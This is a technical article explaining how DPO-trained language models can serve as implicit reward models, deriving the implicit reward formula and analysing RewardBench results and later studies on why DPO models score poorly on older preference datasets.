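# DPO-trained models as reward models: the RewardBench finding and later tests of it

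## How a DPO-trained model can be used to score answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The trained model can also serve as a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score intended to track human preference, because this score can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They found that many DPO-trained models picked the better chat answer about as often as purpose-built reward models did, and that several did well on safety. On tests drawn from older collections of human preferences, however, most DPO-trained models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

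Developers had mostly released DPO-trained models as chat assistants, without intending them to judge answers. But as Ai2 pointed out in its *RewardBench* announcement, DPO had become so common that most aligned models at the time could also serve as reward models.

### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind the early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Labellers read a prompt and two answers, then pick the answer they think is better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair. Developers collect comparisons because people find it hard to give an answer an absolute score.

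Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$. Then the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

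where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference matters. Add 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt, and all the predicted preferences stay the same. (So rewards on this scale have no natural zero, and comparing the score of an answer to one prompt with the score of an answer to another means very little.)

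An explicit reward model learns $r$ directly. Developers take a language model and attach a linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. They then adjust the model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. A pair that the model gets right by two points costs 0.13; one that it gets wrong by two points costs 2.13. This is ordinary classification, with the twist that the classifier's output for a single answer is a score anyone can reuse.

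### From a reward to a policy, and back

In RLHF the finished reward model drives a second stage of training. Call the language model in training the policy, $\pi$, and call the frozen copy from which it started the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. This penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward text on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a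 handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Maximising the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same as minimising the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, turns it into one. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, on which the policy has no effect. KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

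$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In other words, the best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

As a recipe this is useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the equation in the other direction. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and it becomes

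$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Under Bradley-Terry only differences between two answers to the same prompt count, and in the difference it cancels:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y_1|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y_2|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)\big]$$

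Substituting this difference into the loss for an explicit reward model, and writing each bracket as the logarithm of a ratio, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)\right]$$

(The version in Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, lacks the logarithms on the probability ratios. That looks like a misprint, as their formula for the reward itself includes one.)

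DPO minimises this loss by adjusting the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the current policy has in the wrong order. So DPO really is training a classifier of preference pairs. The classifier's score for a single answer is

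$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

and this is the implicit reward. It measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, on a log scale. The loss constrains only the gap between the two scores, so a policy can make both answers less probable than before, provided the rejected one falls further. A chosen answer may therefore have a negative implicit reward and still win.

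### Scoring a pair

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. To score an existing answer, an evaluator runs the prompt and answer through the policy and adds up the answer's token log-probabilities, does the same with the reference model, and subtracts the second total from the first. This requires no text generation. *RMGAP* (2026), a recent benchmark of how well reward models generalise, still includes DPO models and scores them this way. The method requires both models, but an evaluator short of memory can run them one after the other.

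Here is an example with made-up numbers, taking $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −120 | −80 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −126 | −83 |
| Difference | 6 | 3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The policy makes A about 400 times more probable than the reference model does ($e^6$), and B only about 20 times more probable ($e^3$), so A gets the higher score. The score gap of 0.3 corresponds to a preference probability of $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 57%, which is only a slight preference for A.

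B is nonetheless $e^{40}$ times as probable as the other answer under the policy, so an evaluator who ranked the answers by the policy's probabilities alone would pick B. But those probabilities also depend on things other than quality, especially length. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer answer tends to have a lower total however good it is. The reference model's total includes the same tokens, so subtracting it removes much of this effect and leaves the change that training made. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models' scores dropped without the reference model or with the wrong one.

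Once a policy is trained, the value of $\beta$ used in scoring doesn't affect which answer gets the higher reward, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number can't change their order. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rewards become 3.0 and 1.5 and the implied probability rises to about 82%, but A is still ahead. RewardBench therefore drops $\beta$ as well as $Z(x)$ and compares only the log ratios. The value of $\beta$ used in training does affect what the policy learns, so two policies trained with different values may well rank a pair differently.

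Repeating the comparison over a test set gives the accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

### Why the match with an explicit reward model is not guaranteed

In theory, the implicit form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, any reward function equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some distribution $\pi$, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

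The proof allows the policy to be any distribution, but a real policy is a neural network with a fixed number of parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong with a small example. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, which makes all three equally likely. Relative to the third answer, the implicit rewards of the first two are then $\beta\theta$ and $-\beta\theta$. Raising the first answer above the third therefore pushes the second below it by the same amount, even though both have higher true rewards than the third.

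No value of $\theta$ fits all the comparisons, so the value DPO learns depends on which comparisons are common in the data. If most of them compare the first answer with the third, DPO learns a positive $\theta$, which ranks those two correctly but gives the best answer the lowest implicit reward. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. An explicit reward model with a free parameter for each answer could rank them all correctly.

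A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Real language models have billions, though still far fewer than there are combinations of prompts and answers, and an explicit reward model is also a finite network. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the quality of the policies that RLHF and DPO produce with unlimited data, which is related to accuracy on pairs but not the same. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. In the opposite case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy, the two methods do equally well.

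When data is limited, DPO and reward-model training can differ in error even if both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model trained to exploit this sparsity can reduce its error to roughly $k \log d / n$, which is much smaller when few of the features matter.

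These constructed cases don't show how well a given DPO model will score a given set of answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that explicit and implicit reward models can share their data, loss and starting language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. The explicit model applies its linear layer to one internal representation of the whole answer. The implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token, including tokens that have little to do with quality. Two such models can fit the same training pairs equally well and still disagree about new ones, so the only way to find out how well either judges new answers is to measure its accuracy on pairs it hasn't seen.

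### What people use the implicit reward for

Accuracy matters most when the scores are used to create training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-trained model write several answers to each prompt and scored them with the model's own implicit reward. They labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO again on the new pairs. This raised the length-adjusted win rates of two models by 8.02 and 9.35 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, without any new outside feedback.

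Chen and colleagues had to make two changes to get this result. With the plain implicit reward, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so subtracting the reference model evidently doesn't remove every effect of length. They added a penalty per character, which brought the average difference to −21 characters. They also mixed some of the original preference data back in, because they regarded the implicit reward as an imperfect stand-in for human preference and didn't want its errors to build up.

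*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair as a measure of difficulty, and uses it to choose which pairs to train on. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, stopping the sum partway gives a score for an unfinished answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to rewarding individual steps in reinforcement learning, but warns that a model trained only on whole answers may score parts of them unreliably.

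Researchers can also use the implicit reward to inspect what training has done to a model. The formula works for any two language models, whether or not DPO connects them, and the log ratio is the reward that would turn the first into the second. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used it to compare Google's Gemma 2 models with Meta's Llama 3 models on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The raw ratio was too noisy because tokens that are very unlikely under both models can have very different log probabilities, so they weighted each token by its average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of models, the weighted reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

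For a DPO model and its own reference model, the same calculation shows what DPO changed. Lambert and colleagues therefore suggest RewardBench as a quick check on a model's safety behaviour, particularly with DPO, where the model being tested is the finished product. If a refusal scores above a harmful answer, training has shifted probability towards refusing, but the model may still be unlikely to refuse. In the example above, training favoured A, but the policy is still far more likely to write B.

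## What RewardBench measured and found

For RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models on the same preference pairs. Some were explicit reward models and many were chat models trained with DPO, which allowed the first broad comparison of the two types.

### The test pairs

| Section | Pairs | Better answer against worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer against a weak model's |
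| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against one that is close in quality or subtly off the point |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a faulty version |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | Pairs from older preference datasets |

The first four sections make up the new dataset and hold 2,985 pairs. (The peer-reviewed version, which Ai2 published in the Findings of NAACL 2025, gives 2,958 in an appendix. The subsets add up to 2,985, so two digits have probably changed places.)

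The easiest Chat pairs match an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo wins 97.7% of comparisons against a common baseline, while Alpaca 7B wins 26.5%. Other pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 had graded many models' answers from 1 to 10. The easiest MT-Bench subset pairs an answer graded 10 with one graded 1, and the hardest, which belongs to Chat Hard, pairs a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. Ai2's researchers checked these pairs by hand and threw out about a tenth of the MT-Bench answers. They also tried to choose pairs in which the better answer was not longer than the worse one, because reward models tend to favour longer answers.

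Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a collection of questions meant to fool language models that act as judges. In its largest subset, Neighbor, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt.

In the Safety section, most of the better answers are refusals. For two of the subsets, the refusals come from GPT-3.5 and the harmful answers from Dolphin, a model without safety training. But in 250 of the 740 pairs, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, and the refusal is the worse answer. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would therefore get about 66% on the section.

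The Reasoning section has 984 pairs of working and buggy code in six programming languages, some differing by only a token or two, and 447 pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions. Its score gives code and mathematics equal weight.

Prior Sets draws on four older sources:

- 6,192 pairs from the Helpful part of Anthropic's test data, the only conversations with more than one turn
- 221 pairs from Anthropic's separate HHH set, named for "helpful, honest, harmless"
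- 1,741 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which comes from Reddit
- 9,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's Learning to Summarize

Anthropic's Harmless split doesn't count towards the score, and its results appear only in an appendix, because Ai2 judged that the Safety section measured the same thing better. The researchers wanted a fair ranking and chose the four sets mainly by elimination after running many models, so the choice wasn't independent of the results.

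### Chat, Safety and Reasoning

These are the accuracies, in percent, from the June 2024 version for three DPO models and one explicit reward model, Starling-RM-34B:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 62.3 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 42.3 |
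| Starling-RM-34B (explicit) | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |

On Chat, Tulu (Ai2's own model) and Zephyr (from Hugging Face) score about the same as Starling. Tulu had a small advantage because it generated the better answers in one subset of 95 pairs, all of which it ranked correctly. This makes little difference, since its Chat score would be 96.6% without that subset.

Some DPO models judged chat poorly. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from Alibaba, scored only 62.3% on the chat section, and the smallest model in the same family scored 35.5%, well below chance. All but one of the explicit reward models scored above 80%. Lambert and colleagues describe DPO models as having higher variance, which is clearly true on this section.

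Safety scores also varied, and models with similar section averages could make different kinds of errors. Tulu-2-DPO-70B preferred the refusal in 82% of the dangerous pairs and the helpful answer in 90% of the harmless ones. Zephyr-7B-beta usually favoured answering, so it was right on 98% of the harmless pairs but only 30% of the dangerous ones. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat leaned towards refusal and was right on 91% of the dangerous pairs but only 42% of the harmless ones. Its section score was 72.0, compared with the 66 a model would get by always preferring the refusal.

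Small differences in training data may explain part of this spread. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, a step that removed refusals, yet the alpha scored 74.3 on Safety and the beta 61.0. UltraRM-13B, an explicit reward model rather than a DPO model, had the same problem. It scored 56.0 and, like Zephyr-7B-beta, tended to favour answering.

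Chat Hard was the section where DPO models seemed to have an edge. Tulu beats Starling there by 60.5 to 57.2, but the lead comes entirely from the 134 pairs in the Neighbor subset, where Tulu gets 70.9% and Starling 31.3%. On the remaining pairs, Starling gets 68.0% and Tulu 56.2%. Many of the DPO chat models score high on Neighbor, including several that do poorly elsewhere. This looks like a real strength, but a narrower one than an edge on hard chat questions in general.

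The reference model also mattered more in some sections than in others. Lambert and colleagues rescored 14 DPO models using only the policy's probabilities. Safety and Chat Hard scores fell for every model, with Safety falling by between 9.8 and 48.7 points. Reasoning scores rose for most models, by as much as 13.7 points, and no model's fell by much. So plain probability was about as useful as the implicit reward for telling good code from buggy code, and Reasoning scores may reflect the policy's ability as a language model more than what it learned from preferences.

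### Prior Sets

On the older datasets (Prior Sets), the scores of DPO models and explicit reward models barely overlap. No DPO model in the June results scored above 57.1, and only one explicit reward model scored below that, at 57.0. The best explicit model scored 75.3. On Chat, the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

| | Helpful | HHH | SHP | Summarize | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 51.6 | 58.4 | 45.4 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
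| Starling-RM-34B | 66.4 | 87.3 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 71.4 |

The section score weights the four sets equally, so each HHH pair counts about 41 times as much as a Summarize pair. The gap between these two models is also widest on HHH. Weighting by the number of pairs instead would give Tulu 53.3% and Starling 65.8%, shrinking the gap from 18.6 points to 12.5, which is still large.

A gap of 10 or 15 points also means more on these sets than on Chat. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the upper limit on accuracy for Anthropic's data and Learning to Summarize at 60 to 70%, because the people labelling the pairs often disagreed. Starling is therefore close to that limit. On Helpful, it beats guessing by 16.4 points, compared with 1.6 for Tulu.

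Tulu scores 45.4% on SHP, which is worse than chance. With 1,741 pairs, random guessing would land within about 2.4 points of 50% 95% of the time, so the score is unlikely to be bad luck. Tulu's implicit reward tends to be higher for the answer that the dataset marks as worse. Most general-purpose DPO chat models also score below 50% on SHP. Apart from the Archangel series of research models, only Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO (61.0%) and Matter-0.1-7B-DPO-preview (52.9%) score above it.

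Larger Tulu models scored slightly higher on Prior Sets. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 47.7, 49.5 and 52.8, respectively. Even the largest scored below nearly every explicit reward model, including some with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

Two other results make the low scores more puzzling. Ai2 also prompted general-purpose language models to compare the two answers and say which was better. On Prior Sets, GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.6 and Llama 3 70B Instruct 70.4, so chat models can evidently predict these preferences when asked. The second result comes from human votes on MT-Bench answers, which the researchers left out of the score because MT-Bench had no formal test set and they worried that models had trained on it. Tulu agreed with these votes 63.9% of the time and Starling 71.9%. That gap is less than half the average gap on Prior Sets, and Tulu's result is well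 above chance.

### How the ranking changed

DPO models looked better in the first version of RewardBench, from March 2024, than they did three months later. Starling-RM-34B led with 81.5, and Tulu-2-DPO-70B came second with 77.0. In the main table of twenty models, nine DPO models beat the best explicit reward model on Chat Hard. Lambert and colleagues called Chat Hard the mirror of Prior Sets, with DPO models dominating the hard prompts.

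By June, explicit reward models held the first seven places among open models and Tulu had dropped to tenth, though its Chat and Prior Sets scores hadn't changed. Eight of the nine models ahead of it were absent from the March table, and three of those were explicit reward models built on Llama 3, which Meta had released in April. Tulu was built on the older Llama 2. The change in ranking therefore reflects newer base models and newer data as well as the difference between implicit and explicit rewards, and the leaderboard can't separate these effects.

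(Tulu's Reasoning score did fall, from 88.9 to 74.1, while Starling-RM-34B's slipped only from 90.3 to 88.5. But the smaller Starling-RM-7B-alpha, also an explicit model, lost over 16 points. Tulu got about 92% on code and 56% on mathematics, so its section score depends heavily on how the two are balanced. Overall scores from March and June aren't really comparable.)

The weight given to Prior Sets matters as well. In March the overall score was a plain average of the five sections. In June, Prior Sets counted half as much as each of the others. This is what the June section scores give under different weights:

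| Model | Prior Sets in full | At half weight (official) | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B (explicit) | 80.4 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 73.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 69.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| UltraRM-13B (explicit) | 68.6 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 65.6 | 68.2 | 71.5 |

Tulu trails Starling by 6.7 points when Prior Sets has full weight and by 3.7 when it is left out. The weight also changes the order of UltraRM and Qwen. UltraRM leads by three points at full weight, the two tie at half weight, and Qwen leads by almost four points without Prior Sets. No weight is obviously correct, because the choice depends on whether one thinks the older datasets in that section measure anything useful.

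### What the researchers concluded

Lambert and colleagues were unsure whether the low DPO scores on the older preference sets came from the models or the datasets. In their list of contributions, they blame the models, which "fail to generalize to popular preference data test sets". They are more cautious when they discuss the older sets, noting that some of the explicit models with high scores, such as UltraRM, had trained on the matching training data, but that the Starling models hadn't and still did well. From this and the low DPO scores, they conclude that the datasets' limits need a lot more research. Elsewhere they write that the benchmark favors DPO methods everywhere except on Prior Sets.

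RewardBench did not include a controlled comparison of DPO and explicit reward models trained from the same base model on the same preference data. It left several differences for later work, including the KL penalty, which applies to DPO but not to explicit reward models, and the number of passes over the training data, which is usually one for explicit models and more for DPO. For some models, including the Qwen chat models, the documentation also didn't make clear which reference model the developers had used.

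The peer-reviewed 2025 version keeps the June scores and the half weight, and still lists the failure to generalise among its findings. Ai2 now makes a weaker claim about Chat Hard, saying only that some DPO models excel there without doing well overall.

A high score on RewardBench may not make a reward model better for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation among top models between RewardBench scores and performance after RLHF. A DPO model that matches an explicit reward model on Chat and Safety may therefore not be an equally good training signal, and the explicit models' lead on the benchmark may not carry over to training either.

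### RewardBench 2 and the disappearance of Prior Sets

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original tests with harder ones built on new prompts from people, and reports that the new scores correlate highly with reward models' performance in later use. The benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets: Factuality, Focus, Math, Precise Instruction Following, Safety and Ties. None corresponds to Prior Sets, so the score doesn't directly measure weakness on Anthropic's Helpful data or SHP.

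Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of that drop may come from the format, because outside the Ties subset each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing is right a quarter of the time. A DPO model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 therefore can't be compared directly with its accuracy on the 2024 pairs. Malik and colleagues mention direct alignment algorithms, the family that includes DPO, as simpler training methods that reportedly work better in many cases than training with a reward model.

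Some descriptions of the original benchmark also leave out Prior Sets. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes RewardBench as having four main tasks and 2,985 prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests ways of guiding language models as judges, reports RewardBench results for Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning and an average, but not for the older datasets in Prior Sets. A four-section average omits the only section that almost completely separated DPO models from explicit reward models. On that average, Tulu-2-DPO-70B trails Starling-RM-34B by less than four points.

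## Why scores fall on the older preference sets

DPO models that did well on Chat scored near or below chance on Prior Sets, and Lambert and colleagues left open whether the models or the datasets caused the low scores. The labels might be noisy, the explicit reward models might have trained on similar data, or the researchers might have scored the DPO models against the wrong reference models. The implicit reward might also depend too much on length or work badly on some kinds of text. Ai2 ran no experiments on the older sets to separate these possibilities, but its scores for each set rule some of them out.

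### Noisy labels

People disagree about which of two answers is better, so some labels in any human preference set are effectively wrong. Suppose a judge would agree with clean labels a share $a$ of the time, and that a share $\eta$ of the labels have flipped at random. The measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\eta)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.3$, a perfect judge gets 70%, the top of the range of ceilings that Lambert and colleagues cite. The right-hand side shows that noise shrinks every judge's distance from 50% by the same factor, here 0.4. Tulu-2-DPO-70B's 51.6% on Anthropic's Helpful data would correspond to 54% on clean labels, and Starling-RM-34B's 66.4% to 91%. So noise can make a large difference between models look small, but it can't push a judge that is better than chance below 50%.

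Tulu's 45.4% on SHP is too far below 50% to be explained by chance, but software also introduces error. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, by the benchmark's developers, puts the unavoidable error in most accuracy scores of this kind at 1 to 3%. That might cast some doubt on Tulu's result alone, but no plausible amount of error explains why all seven Qwen1.5 chat models scored between 33.3% and 38.9% on SHP.

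These models do detect a signal related to Reddit votes, but they tend to prefer the response with fewer votes. Reversing the smallest Qwen model's verdicts would give a score of 66.7%, almost the same as the 66.8% that GPT-4 Turbo got when Ai2 prompted it to act as a judge.

(One explicit reward model, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, also scored far below chance on SHP, at 33.8%. It deserves little weight. The same model got 0.6% on C++ code and 100% on Python, and the developers found that a DeBERTa reward model gave five identical inputs in one batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74.)

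The labels also can't be as noisy as the cited ceilings suggest, at least if the noise is random. The explicit reward model RM-Mistral-7B got 80.9% on SHP, so at most about 19% of those labels can be flipped. Ai2 had kept only SHP pairs with a wide margin between the ratings, which should have made them easier. On HHH, GPT-4 Turbo got 91.4%, so fewer than 9% of its labels can be flipped. Tulu's best score on the four sets is its 58.4% on HHH, but correcting for that much noise would raise it only to about 60%, and Starling got 87.3% on the same labels. Noise narrows the gaps between scores on these sets, but the tables show that it isn't why DPO models do worse than explicit ones.

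### Familiar training data

A reward model has an obvious advantage on a test set if it trained on the matching training data, as UltraRM-13B and PairRM did and the Starling models did not. The size of the advantage varies a lot:

| Model | Trained on these sets? | Helpful | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B (explicit) | All three | 66.9 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| PairRM (explicit) | All three | 64.8 | 58.7 | 71.2 |
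| hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b (explicit) | Anthropic's | 75.7 | 63.1 | 58.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B (explicit) | No | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | No known overlap | 51.6 | 45.4 | 55.8 |

The model with only 3 billion parameters that trained on Anthropic's data has the best Helpful score of any model in the study, so familiarity clearly can help. But PairRM trained on SHP and still did worse there than Starling, which didn't. Starling also matches UltraRM on Helpful. Familiar data probably explains much of the distance between a good explicit model and the best ones. It doesn't explain why Starling beats Tulu by 15 points on Helpful and 22 on SHP. (Starling's training set, Nectar, could still share prompts with Anthropic's data even though Starling never trained on Anthropic's preference labels. That would weaken the comparison on Helpful, though not on SHP.)

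DPO models can do well on SHP. The seven DPO models in the Archangel series, which accompanied *KTO* (2024), a proposal for a related training method, scored between 58.2% and 67.9% on it. The 7-billion-parameter Archangel model built on Llama scored 67.9% on SHP and 57.8% on Chat, while Tulu's 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% on SHP and 97.5% on Chat. The simplest explanation is that the Archangel training data included SHP or something much like it, but this is an inference from the scores.

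The same seven models got only 50.9 to 54.5% on Helpful and 48.3 to 52.0% on Summarize. The explanation for the Helpful scores depends on whether the Archangel models had also trained on Anthropic's conversations. If they had, the implicit reward itself would look like the problem, since a small explicit model reached 75.7% with such data. If they hadn't, Helpful was another unfamiliar set. Either way, the SHP scores show that the implicit reward can represent the kind of preferences found on Reddit, so the low scores of Tulu and Zephyr on SHP are not a fixed limit of the method.

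### The reference model

An implicit reward is only meaningful relative to the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about chance. Removing the reference altogether lowered the 14 models' average scores across the four core sections by between 4.5 and 18 points. A mistake about the reference could therefore produce scores like those DPO models got on Prior Sets.

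This explanation is hard to believe for Tulu, because Ai2 trained it and presumably knew which model it had started from. A wrong reference should also have kept both Tulu and Zephyr from scoring high on Chat.

The Qwen chat models are another matter. Their documentation didn't identify the reference model, and they were the only ones to improve on Chat when Ai2 dropped it:

| Model | Chat with reference | Chat without | Change |
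|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 62.3 | 87.4 | +25.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 88.0 | +30.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 53.6 | 89.4 | +35.8 |

The other 11 models all lost between 1.7 and 16.2 points. An unsuitable reference is a plausible explanation, and if so, we can learn little about DPO from Qwen's scores on Prior Sets, which are among the lowest in the study. But the evidence is mixed. Without the reference, the same three Qwen models lost about 30 points on Chat Hard and 27 to 31 on Safety, so whatever Ai2 used as the reference improved those scores, which a completely wrong one shouldn't have done. The comparison also covers only the core sections, so it doesn't show how the Qwen models would have scored on SHP without a reference.

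Some apparent independent confirmations of the RewardBench result measure something else. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, report that preference-trained models, including Zephyr and Tulu, rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on several common datasets, among them Anthropic's data and SHP. Their "ranking accuracy" uses no reference model and counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, Tulu-2-DPO-7B scored 42%, although perfect training on ideal data would have brought it to 90% or more. The researchers note that RewardBench uses a different measure, and they consider theirs more important in practice because people sample text from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference-model probabilities.

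The two measures can easily disagree, and the DPO loss shows why. For a single pair, let

$$c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}$$

so that $c$ is positive when the reference model finds the rejected answer more probable. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss drops below $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is its value before training begins. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that the policy's own probabilities rank the pair correctly only once the loss reaches $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or less. In the worked example from the first section, with $\beta = 0.1$ and answer A as the chosen one, $c$ is 43 and the threshold is about 0.013. The actual loss is 0.55. The implicit reward has the pair right, and the policy's probabilities are nowhere near it.

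In experiments that used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's data, the gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses kept growing. But by the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. A model can therefore have low ranking accuracy and still have a good implicit reward, so low ranking accuracy isn't evidence for or against the scores on Prior Sets.

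### Length

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small per-token bias, positive or negative, grows with the length of the answer. If each token contributes −0.02 on average, a 50-token answer gets −1 and a 200-token answer gets −4, regardless of quality. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes only the part of the length effect that the DPO model and the reference model share.

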